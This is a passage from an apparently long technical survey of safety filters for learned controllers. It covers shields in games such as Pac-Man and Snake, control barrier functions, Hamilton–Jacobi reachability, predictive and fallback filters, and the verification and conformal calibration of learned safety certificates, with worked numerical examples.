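With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still helped in the largest maze, where the average score rose from −129 to 340.

### A limit on each action is not a limit on the run

Suppose a robot crosses three rooms, and its chance of failure over the whole run must not exceed 20 per cent. The last room has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of failure, and each of the first two offers a shortcut with its own 10 per cent chance. Taking one shortcut gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent. In either room, the risk from that point on is 19 per cent with the shortcut and 10 per cent without it, if the robot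 takes no later shortcut. Any value of δ therefore allows both shortcuts or neither. To allow exactly one, the shield's decision must depend on what the robot did earlier.

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a complete record of the run cannot always be both safe and fully permissive. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the probability of a fatal action must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets this limit, but one that takes it on both sides does not. When the robot is on the left and proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action on the right to stay safe, and so it interferes with a policy that is fatal only on the right and meets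 the limit.

The designer therefore has to choose which acceptable policies to rule out. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken, which is safe but very restrictive. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the agent exceed the limit.

Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs. They start with the strictest shield and add recorded choices one by one, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield then allows still meets the limit. The table shows their results, with a limit of 20 per cent, for a simulated delivery drone trained without regard for safety.

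| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed allowance per action | 24% | 100% |
| Built from logs | 20% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |

The fixed allowance blocked nothing, and the drone failed as often as without a shield. The shields built step by step are sometimes less useful. When the drone chose its actions at random, the shield built from logs allowed no more than the strictest one, probably because random runs rarely repeat a history. New choices must also be added to a shield built during operation only after a run ends, because updating after every step can allow policies that break the limit, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

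### Computing the shield while the system runs

The shields of Alshiekh and of Jansen require an analysis of every relevant state in advance. Könighofer and colleagues analyse only the states that the system can reach soon, using the time in which it carries out its previous decision. They tested this online shielding on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake can turn only at crossings:

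1. When the snake enters a corridor, the program works out where the opponent could be by the time the snake reaches the next crossing.
2. It models what both snakes could do for a set number of steps after that.
3. A model checker computes the collision risk of each corridor that leads out of the crossing.
4. If the opponent turns in the meantime, the program can recompute the risks with that uncertainty removed.
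5. At the crossing, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

In 200 measurements per setting, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about 3 seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so with close to 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The length of the snakes had little effect on the time. A learner trained with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead had no collisions during training and later won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a learner trained without a shield.

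Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points. Otherwise, the snake may enter a corridor that looks safe but whose exits are all dangerous. They also recommend the method only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time.

### Rules about what must eventually happen

A shield that only blocks violations cannot make a robot keep returning to a charging station. This requirement is not a safety property, because no finite delay violates it, so the robot can put off the visit forever without the shield intervening. A deadline, such as a visit at least every 50 steps, would let a shield enforce the rule, but it would also rule out useful trips that take longer.

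*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that changes the probabilities of actions instead. A program uses the rule and a map of possible transitions to compute three sets of actions: those the policy must never take, those it must eventually stop taking, and those it must keep taking if it keeps returning to states where they are available. The shield sets the probabilities of actions in the first set to zero. It lowers the probabilities of those in the second set each time the policy takes one, and raises the probabilities of those in the third each time the policy could take one but doesn't.

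A parameter γ sets the size of these changes. Suppose the robot's policy turns towards the charger at a junction with probability 0.1 and goes straight on with probability 0.9. After n missed turns, the shield adds γn to the probability of turning, then divides both values by their sum. With γ = 0.1, the probability of turning is 0.6/1.5 = 40 per cent after five missed turns and 2.1/3 = 70 per cent after twenty. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent and γ = 0.1, the robot is certain to turn after 170 missed turns, or after 17 if γ = 1. An operator can raise γ when the battery runs low.

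Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the rule if it starts in a state from which the rule can be satisfied. This guarantee adds little in an environment where every state can be reached from every other, because a policy that gives every action some probability will eventually visit the charger even without the shield. But over 383 simulated grids, the shield led to far more visits to the target region than randomly varying the policy did, for a similar average reward. Higher values of γ brought more visits and less reward, and reward fell more steeply where the target was far from the rewarding area.

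### When the shield cannot see the state

Like the car's filter, the tank's shield has to allow for errors in its readings. If the gauge may be off by 1 litre and the valve is closed, the shield must open the valve at readings of 1 or 2 and keep it closed at 3 or above. The shield is still safe, but it leaves no choice about when to open the valve.

If the gauge may be off by 2 litres, a reading of 2 could mean 1 litre, where the valve must open, or 4 litres, where it must stay closed. Unless earlier readings rule one of these out, no action is certain to be safe. The designer then needs a better gauge, a larger tank or a rule that accepts some risk, because a better controller would not help.

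*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a shield that combines the policy's probabilities with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, rather than sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This lets it use uncertain information where a strict shield would have to assume the worst case. But because the method balances safety against reward, it does not provide a hard guarantee of safety.

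### Growth of the state space

The number of states in a game is the product of the numbers of states in its parts. Each ten-litre tank has 54 states, so two tanks have 54² = 2,916 combined states and five have about 459 million. If the tanks are independent, each can have its own shield, but if they share a supply pipe, they may need one shield built from the combined model.

The most effective remedy is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, the dots the player collects matter for the score but not for avoiding ghosts. Leaving them out shrank the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Jansen and colleagues then analysed each decision separately and ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within ten steps. In a warehouse test, they shielded only the busiest crossings. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to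 71 per cent, and shielding more had little further effect. A survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes how other researchers split one shield for a team of robots into several, each responsible for some of the robots.

Splitting the problem can hide dangers that arise only in combination. Jansen and colleagues computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. The player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate risk is zero. The combined estimate is therefore also zero, even though the player is trapped. A model that includes both ghosts would show the danger, but it has to cover every combination of their positions.

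## Adjusting continuous actions by optimization against a safety certificate

A shield chooses from a finite list of actions, but a steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range. Filters for such systems usually solve a small optimization problem at each step to find the safe action nearest to the one the base policy proposed. To identify safe actions, the filter needs a certificate, which is a function or precomputed set whose conditions, if met at each step, imply that the constraint keeps holding.

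Three families of filter differ in how much work they require in advance. For control barrier functions, an engineer finds a formula beforehand. Reachability methods compute the whole safe set beforehand, usually on a grid. Planning filters store little and search for a safe trajectory at every step.

### Control barrier functions

Suppose a robot moves along a line, its position x must stay below 1, and its action u is its velocity. Let h = 1 − x be the room it has left. A filter could leave the robot alone until h reaches zero and then stop it, but that allows no room for error. A control barrier function instead limits how fast h may shrink:

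ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number the designer picks. If h shrank as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any h that meets the condition stays on or above this curve, so a robot that starts with h above zero keeps it above zero.

In this example ḣ = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(1 − x). With α = 2 and x = 0.8, the robot may move toward the boundary at up to 0.4. If the base policy proposes 1.0, the filter returns 0.4, the nearest allowed velocity. It leaves a proposal of 0.3 unchanged, and also any velocity away from the boundary. If the policy kept proposing 1.0, the robot would, with the filter applied, reach about x = 0.93 after half a second and 0.97 after a second.

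α determines when the filter intervenes. With α = 2, a proposal of 1.0 passes until x = 0.5, and with α = 10 it passes until x = 0.9. A small α slows the robot early and gently but causes more unnecessary interventions.

For a general system, write ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the action affects it. If u_p is the proposed action and ∇h the gradient of h, the filter solves

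minimize ‖u − u_p‖² over u
subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

Actuator limits and further barriers are additional constraints. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Their program also includes a control Lyapunov function, a similar condition that draws the system towards its goal.

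With one barrier and no actuator limits, the optimization has a closed-form solution. The filter returns u_p + s·c/‖c‖² if s is positive and u_p otherwise, where c = ∇h·g(x) and s is the amount by which the proposed action u_p falls short of the condition. For the robot, c = −1. The proposal gives ḣ = −1, but the condition requires at least −0.4, so s = 0.6 and the filter returns 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the robot could also move sideways and the policy proposed (1.0, 0.5), the filter would return (0.4, 0.5), changing only the movement towards the boundary.

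### Finding a barrier that the actuators can honour

The program is easy to solve once h is known, and most of the effort goes into finding h. For the car of the earlier sections, the distance d to the line does not work directly as h. The car's action is an acceleration a, but d changes at the rate −v, which does not contain a, so the program cannot satisfy its constraint by adjusting a.

One remedy, called a high-order barrier function, is to apply the condition twice. The first application gives v ≤ αd, a speed limit that falls as the car nears the line. Treating αd − v as a new barrier then gives a condition on the acceleration. When the car is exactly at the speed limit, it must slow at αv or more. With α = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, it must slow at 10 m/s² or more, but the brakes deliver only 5, so the quadratic program has no solution. With α = 0.5 the brakes are just strong enough,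 but the car must then stay at least 20 metres from the line at that speed, twice its braking distance.

A better barrier, h = d − v²/10, uses the braking distance. The condition becomes a ≤ 5αh/v − 5. It requires full braking when h = 0 and less when h is positive, so an acceptable action always exists. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, h is 10 metres. With α = 1 the filter allows any acceleration up to zero, and with α = 0.5 it requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s².

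The designer must therefore first find h and prove that every state with h ≥ 0 has an available action that meets the condition. Schoellig and colleagues note that this usually takes less computation than finding the safe set on a grid but protects only part of the largest safe set, and that barriers are hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

For some systems, engineers already know a convex safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* shows how to turn this set into a barrier, using the factor by which the set would have to shrink for the current state to lie on its edge. The resulting filter is a single quadratic program with one parameter for how early to intervene, whereas the paper finds that existing set-based filters typically act only at the boundary.

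### Reachability and the safety value

A reachability method computes a safety value V(x) for each state x, so nobody has to guess a formula. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines V(x) as the largest value, over all possible controls, of the smallest safety margin along the resulting trajectory from x. A state is safe if V(x) is zero or more.

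Let ℓ(x) be the margin at this moment, such as the distance to the line, and let w be a disturbance within stated bounds. In discrete time, the safety value satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. The controller picks u to maximize this margin, assuming the disturbance then takes its worst possible value. To solve the equation, a program sets V = ℓ at every grid point and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

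For example, a car moves in one-second steps and can change its speed by 1 m/s before each step. It is 5 metres from the line and travelling at 3 m/s. The first estimate of V is 5. In the first round, the best action is to slow to 2 m/s, which leaves 3 metres, so the estimate drops to 3. The second round adds a step at 1 m/s and lowers the estimate to 2. In the third round, the car can stand still, so V stays at 2. If a slippery road may carry the car an extra half metre in each second it moves, V is 1.

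In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w) }

The solver starts from V = ℓ at the end of the time horizon and works backwards. *From Space to Time* (2025) gives a version that also includes a target to reach. If the horizon is long enough, V often stops depending on time, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses only this converged value.

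At run time, the filter looks up V for the states the proposed action could lead to. It passes the action if V is at least zero in all of them and otherwise takes the action with the highest worst-case V. Apart from grid error, this is a least-restrictive filter, because the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. A designer who wants earlier and smoother intervention can use V as the barrier h in the quadratic program. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) cautions that V generally has kinks, while the usual barrier theory requires a function with a continuous gradient.

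Looking up a value takes little computation, but a grid with M points for each of n state variables has Mⁿ points. For M = 101, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸ and six need more than 10¹². At one number per point, the six-variable grid takes up several terabytes. Grid methods are therefore limited to about five or six state variables. A standard quadrotor model has 12, so even a coarse grid with 31 points per variable would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ values. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports results for up to 80 dimensions, but someone then has to check the approximation.

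### Planning a safe trajectory at every step

A predictive safety filter needs neither a barrier formula nor a grid over the whole state space. It accepts an action only if it can plan a safe trajectory that starts with that action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the problem for a plan of N steps as

minimize ‖u₀ − u_p‖ over u₀, …, u_(N−1)
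subject to x₀ = the current state
x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for each step
every state and action in the plan within its limits
x_N in the terminal set

The terminal set, a small safe set with a known controller, ensures safety after the plan ends. The filter executes only u₀, then plans again from the new state.

If the plan is too short, the correction can be much larger than safety requires. The car is again 20 metres from the line at 10 m/s, with one-second steps and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². The base policy proposes speeding up at 2 m/s², and the terminal set requires the car to be at rest at or before the line. With a three-step plan (N = 3), the acceptable first action nearest to the proposal is to hold speed, because two seconds of full braking then stop the car at the line. With N = 2, the car must stop within two seconds, so it has to brake fully from the start and stops 10 metres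 short of the line.

A plan may exist at one step and not at the next, for instance because the terminal controller keeps the system safe without keeping it inside the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle this as follows:

1. Try to solve the problem with all N steps. If that works, execute the first action and note the time.
2. If not, solve it with the horizon shortened by the number of steps since the last success. The rest of the old plan is a solution to this shorter problem, so one exists as long as the model is exact.
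3. Keep shortening the horizon until a full plan exists again.
4. If the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

The designer prepares a model, a terminal set and its controller in advance, but most of the computation happens at run time. For a linear system with linear limits, the optimization problem is a quadratic program with N stages. For a nonlinear system it is usually nonconvex, so a solver may take a long time or miss a solution. A filter should always have a checked action ready for such cases, and the remaining actions of the last plan are the natural choice.

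Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The learner had to swing it from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set contained slow-moving states within 30 degrees of hanging, where applying no torque is safe. The filter planned 20 steps ahead in real time, and the learner succeeded after eight attempts without a violation. The same learner broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the learned model became more accurate.

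### Using a ready-made fallback policy

Engineers often already have a fallback policy, such as "brake" or "move to the hard shoulder", and simulating it is easier than optimizing a whole plan. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that simulate a fallback policy. All three also need a terminal set.

- A **backup barrier function** simulates the fallback policy from the current state and takes the smallest margin along the way as h. It then solves a quadratic program with a constraint for each of many points on the simulated trajectory. The action it executes is the solution of this program, not the fallback action.
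- **Model predictive shielding** simulates the base policy for one time step and the fallback policy after that. If the whole trajectory is safe and ends in the terminal set, the base policy acts for that step. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.
- **gatekeeper** runs the same test for many switching times and finds the longest period for which the base policy can act before the fallback policy has to take over. If that period is longer than zero, the base policy acts.

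For example, a car approaches a level crossing at 10 m/s, and its learned policy proposes to hold that speed. No train is due and the road beyond is clear, but the car must not stop on the tracks, which begin 12 metres ahead and end 16 metres ahead. The fallback policy is full braking, which stops the car in 10 metres. With half-second steps, model predictive shielding tests driving for one step, or 5 metres, and then braking. The car would stop after 15 metres, on the tracks, so the filter brakes immediately. gatekeeper also tests driving for a full second before braking. The car would then stop after 20 metres, beyond the tracks, so the filter lets it drive on.

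Kim and colleagues tested the same difference in simulation. A robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback policy was to hide in a pocket at the side. In a second test, a car drove along a clear lane with a moving vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback policy was to change to an empty lane farther over.

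| Filter | Hallway: base policy acts | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: time per decision | Highway: base policy acts | Highway: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then left as soon as a later retreat was certain to work. On the highway, the first two filters began unnecessary lane changes because they evaluated safety using the fallback manoeuvre, which passed close to the other vehicle. The car reached its goal with all three filters.

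These are averages over five runs with one fallback policy per task, so the exact percentages would change with another design. But Kim and colleagues prove that part of the ranking holds generally. Gatekeeper accepts the base policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper's search includes the one-step switch. It also accepts the base policy wherever the backup barrier function is inactive throughout a surrounding region of its safe set.

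The longer search requires a longer forecast of the obstacle's motion. In the hallway, gatekeeper needed a 22-second forecast because it planned up to 10 seconds of normal driving and 12 seconds of retreat. If the search horizon is short or its time steps are coarse, the filter behaves almost like model predictive shielding. With any of the three, a poor fallback policy shrinks the set of states from which the system can recover.

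### What happens between two decisions

The barrier condition assumes that the filter can change the action at every instant. But a computer calculates an action and holds it for an interval T before calculating the next one. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the condition only when the computer calculates an action does not guarantee safety.

For example, with α = 2, the filter allows the robot on the line a velocity of up to 0.4 at x = 0.8. If the filter holds that velocity for 0.6 seconds, the robot reaches 1.04, past the boundary at 1. In general, if the filter decides every T seconds, a robot moving at the allowed limit has (1 − αT)h of room left at the next decision. It stays safe if T is at most 0.5 seconds with α = 2, or at most 0.1 seconds with α = 10. A larger α makes the filter intervene later, so it has to decide more often.

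A designer can also write the condition for the next sample directly, as h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1. This prevents violations at the samples but not between them. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and checks its position every 0.1 seconds moves a metre between checks, so its path could cross a thin post even if the condition holds at every check.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin δ to the right-hand side so that the constraint holds at all times, not just at the samples. The margin grows in proportion to T because h can change more over a longer interval. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations and proves that the system stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding the action is small enough. This approach suits a constraint that is somewhat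 stricter than safety requires.

Methods that simulate a fallback policy must simulate it as it will actually run. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore updates the simulated fallback action only once per sampling interval, and obtains a safe set for the controller that the computer can execute.

### Disturbances and model errors

The direct remedy for a barrier function is to require its condition to hold under the worst disturbance. If wind can push the robot towards the boundary at up to 0.1, its allowed velocity at x = 0.8 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Without this correction, a steady wind would carry a robot moving at the limit to x = 1.05, where the filter makes it back away as fast as the wind pushes. With α = 10, it would end up at 1.01. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues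 (2016) analysed how barriers behave under such model errors and gave conditions under which the program's answer varies continuously with the state.

Reachability accounts for disturbances by taking the minimum over w. This gives the best guarantee available for a given disturbance bound, but it assumes that the disturbance can stay at that bound forever. To handle disturbances that are strong but brief, *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) proposes a certificate that measures the least total effort a disturbance would need to cause a failure while the fallback policy is in control.

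Suppose the fallback policy for the robot on the line is to stand still, and effort is the speed of the push multiplied by its duration. At x = 0.8, it takes an effort of 0.2 to cause a failure, but a gust that pushes at speed 2 for 0.04 seconds has an effort of only 0.08. If the total effort over the whole run stays below 0.1, the filter can leave the base policy alone until x = 0.9. A barrier that guards against a push of speed 2 at every moment would require u ≤ 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 at x = 0.8, which would drive the robot backwards even in calm air.

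In a simulated crowd whose members moved faster than the robot, So and colleagues' method balanced safety and completed trips better than reachability filters did with any of the disturbance bounds tested. Small bounds led to collisions, and large ones kept the robot from making progress. The proof's effort budget covers the whole run, so a long mission with many gusts can exhaust it. The proof applies to the exact certificate, but the experiments used a learned approximation.

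A predictive filter allows for errors by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Errors may build up over the course of a plan, so the limits tighten with each step. In the pendulum experiment, they were 2 per cent tighter one step ahead, about 20 per cent after ten steps and 38 per cent after twenty. The increase slows because the controller can correct part of each error as it replans. The filter also kept its plans in regions where the learned model's predictions had low uncertainty.

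Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any amount of tightening, safety holds with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem does not specify how small the error must be, and they set the tightening for the pendulum by repeated simulation.

For linear systems, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) plans a tube of possible states around the trajectory and keeps the whole tube within the limits. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) stores a feedback rule instead of a fixed list of actions, so the fallback can react to disturbances. For any disturbances within the bounds, this rule keeps the system within the constraints and returns it to the safe set within N steps.

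All these margins depend on a bound that may be wrong. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan. They add a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states from which a valid plan exists.

### Reducing the computation at run time

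Solving a quadratic program at every step can be a problem even when each one is usually fast. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. In an aircraft, engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight condition, and the solver may miss a deadline or make numerical errors. In reinforcement learning, thousands of simulated robots train in parallel, and each needs a solution at every step.

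They use the fact that only a few constraints usually determine the answer. These are the active constraints, the ones that the corrected action meets with nothing to spare. Once the filter knows which constraints are active, it can calculate the action with a formula:

1. Assume that the same constraints are active as at the last step.
2. Calculate the action from the formula.
3. Check that the action satisfies all other constraints and that none of the assumed ones is pulling it further from the proposal than necessary.
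4. If both checks succeed, execute the action. Otherwise call the solver to find the new active set.

The result at each step is exactly the one the solver would have given. In a simulation with three quadrotors and 16 obstacles, the program had 54 barrier constraints and 18 actuator limits. The method called the solver in 112 of 2,000 steps and was 6.74 times faster on average. In an aircraft simulation, the method had to search for a new active set in 8 of 3,000 steps. The worst case hardly improves, though, because some steps still need the solver, and a real-time system has to leave time for them.

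For linear systems whose constraints have a suitable structure, the filter needs no solver. Mousavi and colleagues show that it reduces to clipping the proposed values between a lower and an upper bound. Linear programming is used beforehand to prove that these bounds never cross.

Fallback simulations are easy to run in parallel because each switching time can be tested independently. When Kim and colleagues did this for gatekeeper, its average decision time in the hallway fell from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, matching model predictive shielding, without changing its decisions.

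Reachability has gained most from faster hardware. Engineers used to compute the safety value once, over minutes or hours, and it became outdated if the wind or the road surface changed. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes the value during operation.

| State variables | Grid points per variable | Desktop processor | Processor for robots |
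|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 112 times a second | 35 times a second |
| 4 | 31 | 61 times a second | 19 times a second |
| 4 | 51 | 4.5 times a second | not reported |

As the last row shows, refining the four-variable grid from 31 to 51 points made the computation about 13 times slower, which leaves little room for larger problems. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with dimension. They checked the solver's results against an established program but have not yet tested it as a safety filter on a robot in changing surroundings.

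### Choosing a method

| Filter | Prepare beforehand | Compute at each step | Main reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A formula h and a proof that the actuators can meet its condition | A small quadratic program or a formula | Nobody can find a suitable h |
| Reachability | The safety value on a grid | A table lookup | More than about five state variables |
| Predictive filter | A terminal set and bounds on model error | An optimization over N steps | Too little time to solve it reliably |
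| Backup barrier function | A fallback policy and a terminal set | A simulation and a quadratic program | The fallback policy is seldom feasible where the system works |
| Model predictive shielding | A fallback policy and a terminal set | One simulation | It blocks progress that would be safe |
| gatekeeper | A fallback policy and a terminal set | Many simulations, possibly in parallel | Nobody can predict the surroundings far enough ahead |

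It helps to settle four questions in order.

1. **How good is the model?** If its errors have no credible bound in some region, keep the system out of that region, because none of these filters gives a guarantee there. If the model is accurate for one second but not for ten, prefer methods that rely on short predictions.

2. **How many state variables affect safety?** Leave out those that do not, as with shields. With three or four left, compute the safety value, and recompute it during operation if conditions change. With five or six, compute it once in advance, if the grid can be coarse enough. Beyond that, use a barrier function or a planning filter.

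3. **How much time does each decision have?** Use the slowest case, on the processor that the system will carry. A motor controller that acts a thousand times a second has one millisecond, which favours a lookup, clipping or a formula. A vehicle that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds, and can often afford to plan.

4. **Is there a fallback policy that people already trust?** If so, start with model predictive shielding, which is the simplest to build and test, and move to gatekeeper if the log shows many unnecessary interventions. If there is only a small set of states that are known to be safe, such as hovering or standing still, a predictive filter can find the way there by itself.

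A team can also combine these methods, for example by computing the safety value for a simplified model with four state variables and using the result as the terminal set of a predictive filter for the full model. The planner then needs fewer steps because it only has to reach this larger set. The team must still show that the full system can stay in the set, because a set that is safe for the simplified model may not be safe for the real machine.

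## Checking a certificate that was learned or rests on imperfect sensing

The certificates described so far came from a formula, a search or a grid. Engineers train a neural network instead when the system has too many state variables for a grid, its equations of motion are unknown, or the robot has only a camera image. The network estimates the safety value, and the filter uses this estimate in place of the exact value.

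The induction then holds only where the learned function satisfies the certificate's condition. Suppose the network overestimates the car's margin, d − v²/10, by 1 metre at 10 m/s. The car then crosses the line at 3.2 m/s, as it would with a distance reading that is 1 metre too long. If the network underestimates the margin by 1 metre, the car just stops a metre early. *ConDR* (2026) draws the same distinction for learned reachability values, where upward errors label unsafe states as safe and downward errors only add caution. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Safety depends on the largest upward error near the boundary, where a policy rewarded for speed may spend much of its time.

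The training method can itself cause upward errors. To make learning stable, engineers usually replace the reachability equation with a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state) }

Here ℓ is the current margin and γ is a number just below 1. Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, and the margin is +1 until then and −1 afterwards. The exact value is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive whenever the failure is seven or more steps away, so the filter approves a state from which failure is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, the same happens at 69 steps or more. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) therefore warns that training with the discounted equation does not certify safety.

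### Proving the condition over a region

For a learned control barrier function h, two statements need proof. The function must be negative in every unsafe state, and in every state where it is zero or more, some available action must satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh. Testing individual states can refute these statements but cannot prove them, because there are infinitely many states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that checks whole regions at once:

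1. Search for a counterexample from many starting points. A single one ends the check.
2. Compute a lower bound on the condition over the whole region, by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines.
3. If the bound is high enough, the region passes.
4. If not, split the region and repeat, until every part passes, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The answer is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

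Splitting a region into smaller ones helps because the bounds get tighter. For example, suppose the program has to show that x² − x + 0.6 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The true minimum is 0.35. A crude method that bounds each term separately combines x² = 0 with x = 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.4, which is too low to prove the claim. From 0 to 0.5, the same method gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so that half passes. From 0.5 to 1, it gives −0.15, and that half passes after one more split. Straight-line bounds are tighter to begin with, and they also improve as regions shrink.

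In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. An older type of solver ran out of time on the same network. The number of state variables matters more than the size of the network. One smaller network, presumably the one for a cart-pole with four state variables, took 36 minutes and 3.0 million regions. A 12-variable quadrotor would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ regions if they had to be equally small throughout, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

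The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are correct. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the verifier's counterexamples guide further training, but the model of the motion, like the certificate, is a network trained on samples. A proof about that model establishes nothing about the machine unless someone also bounds the model's error.

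If part of the region fails, a team cannot simply cut it out of the safe set, because the system might enter it from a neighbouring state that passed. The team has to retrain the function or find a smaller safe set, then verify again.

### Calibrating on recorded runs

Where proof is out of reach, a team can measure how wrong the certificate has been and add a margin. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin:

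1. Record n runs that played no part in training.
2. Score each run by its worst error, such as the largest amount by which the network overestimated the car's margin.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5 per cent, this is the 95th score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the filter subtracts 0.8 metres from every estimate. The worst error in a new run then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8 metres, provided the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 runs was equally likely.

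The 5 per cent is an average over possible new runs and sets of calibration runs, so it does not apply to each kind of road separately. If one run in ten is on a wet road, the chance could be 2 per cent on dry roads and 32 per cent on wet ones. If the weather changes so that half of all runs are on wet roads, the overall chance rises to 17 per cent. Switching on the filter can also shift the distribution of runs, because its interventions lead to states the calibration runs never reached.

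Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested calibration on a robot that tips an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The camera can show a spill but not what is in the bottle. They used 50 recorded spills to set the filter to accept at most 12 per cent of spilling motions. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, it accepted 14 per cent, but it also blocked 82 per cent of harmless motions with an empty bottle. Adding a touch sensor did not change the error rate, which calibration controls, but the filter then blocked only 40 per cent of the harmless motions.

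### Calibrating a policy that changes

A new policy acts differently from the one that produced the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by limiting how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. If the safe policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a) and the new one chooses it with probability π(a), the deployed policy uses probabilities proportional to min{π(a), βπ₀(a)}. A larger β allows the deployed policy to differ more from the safe one.

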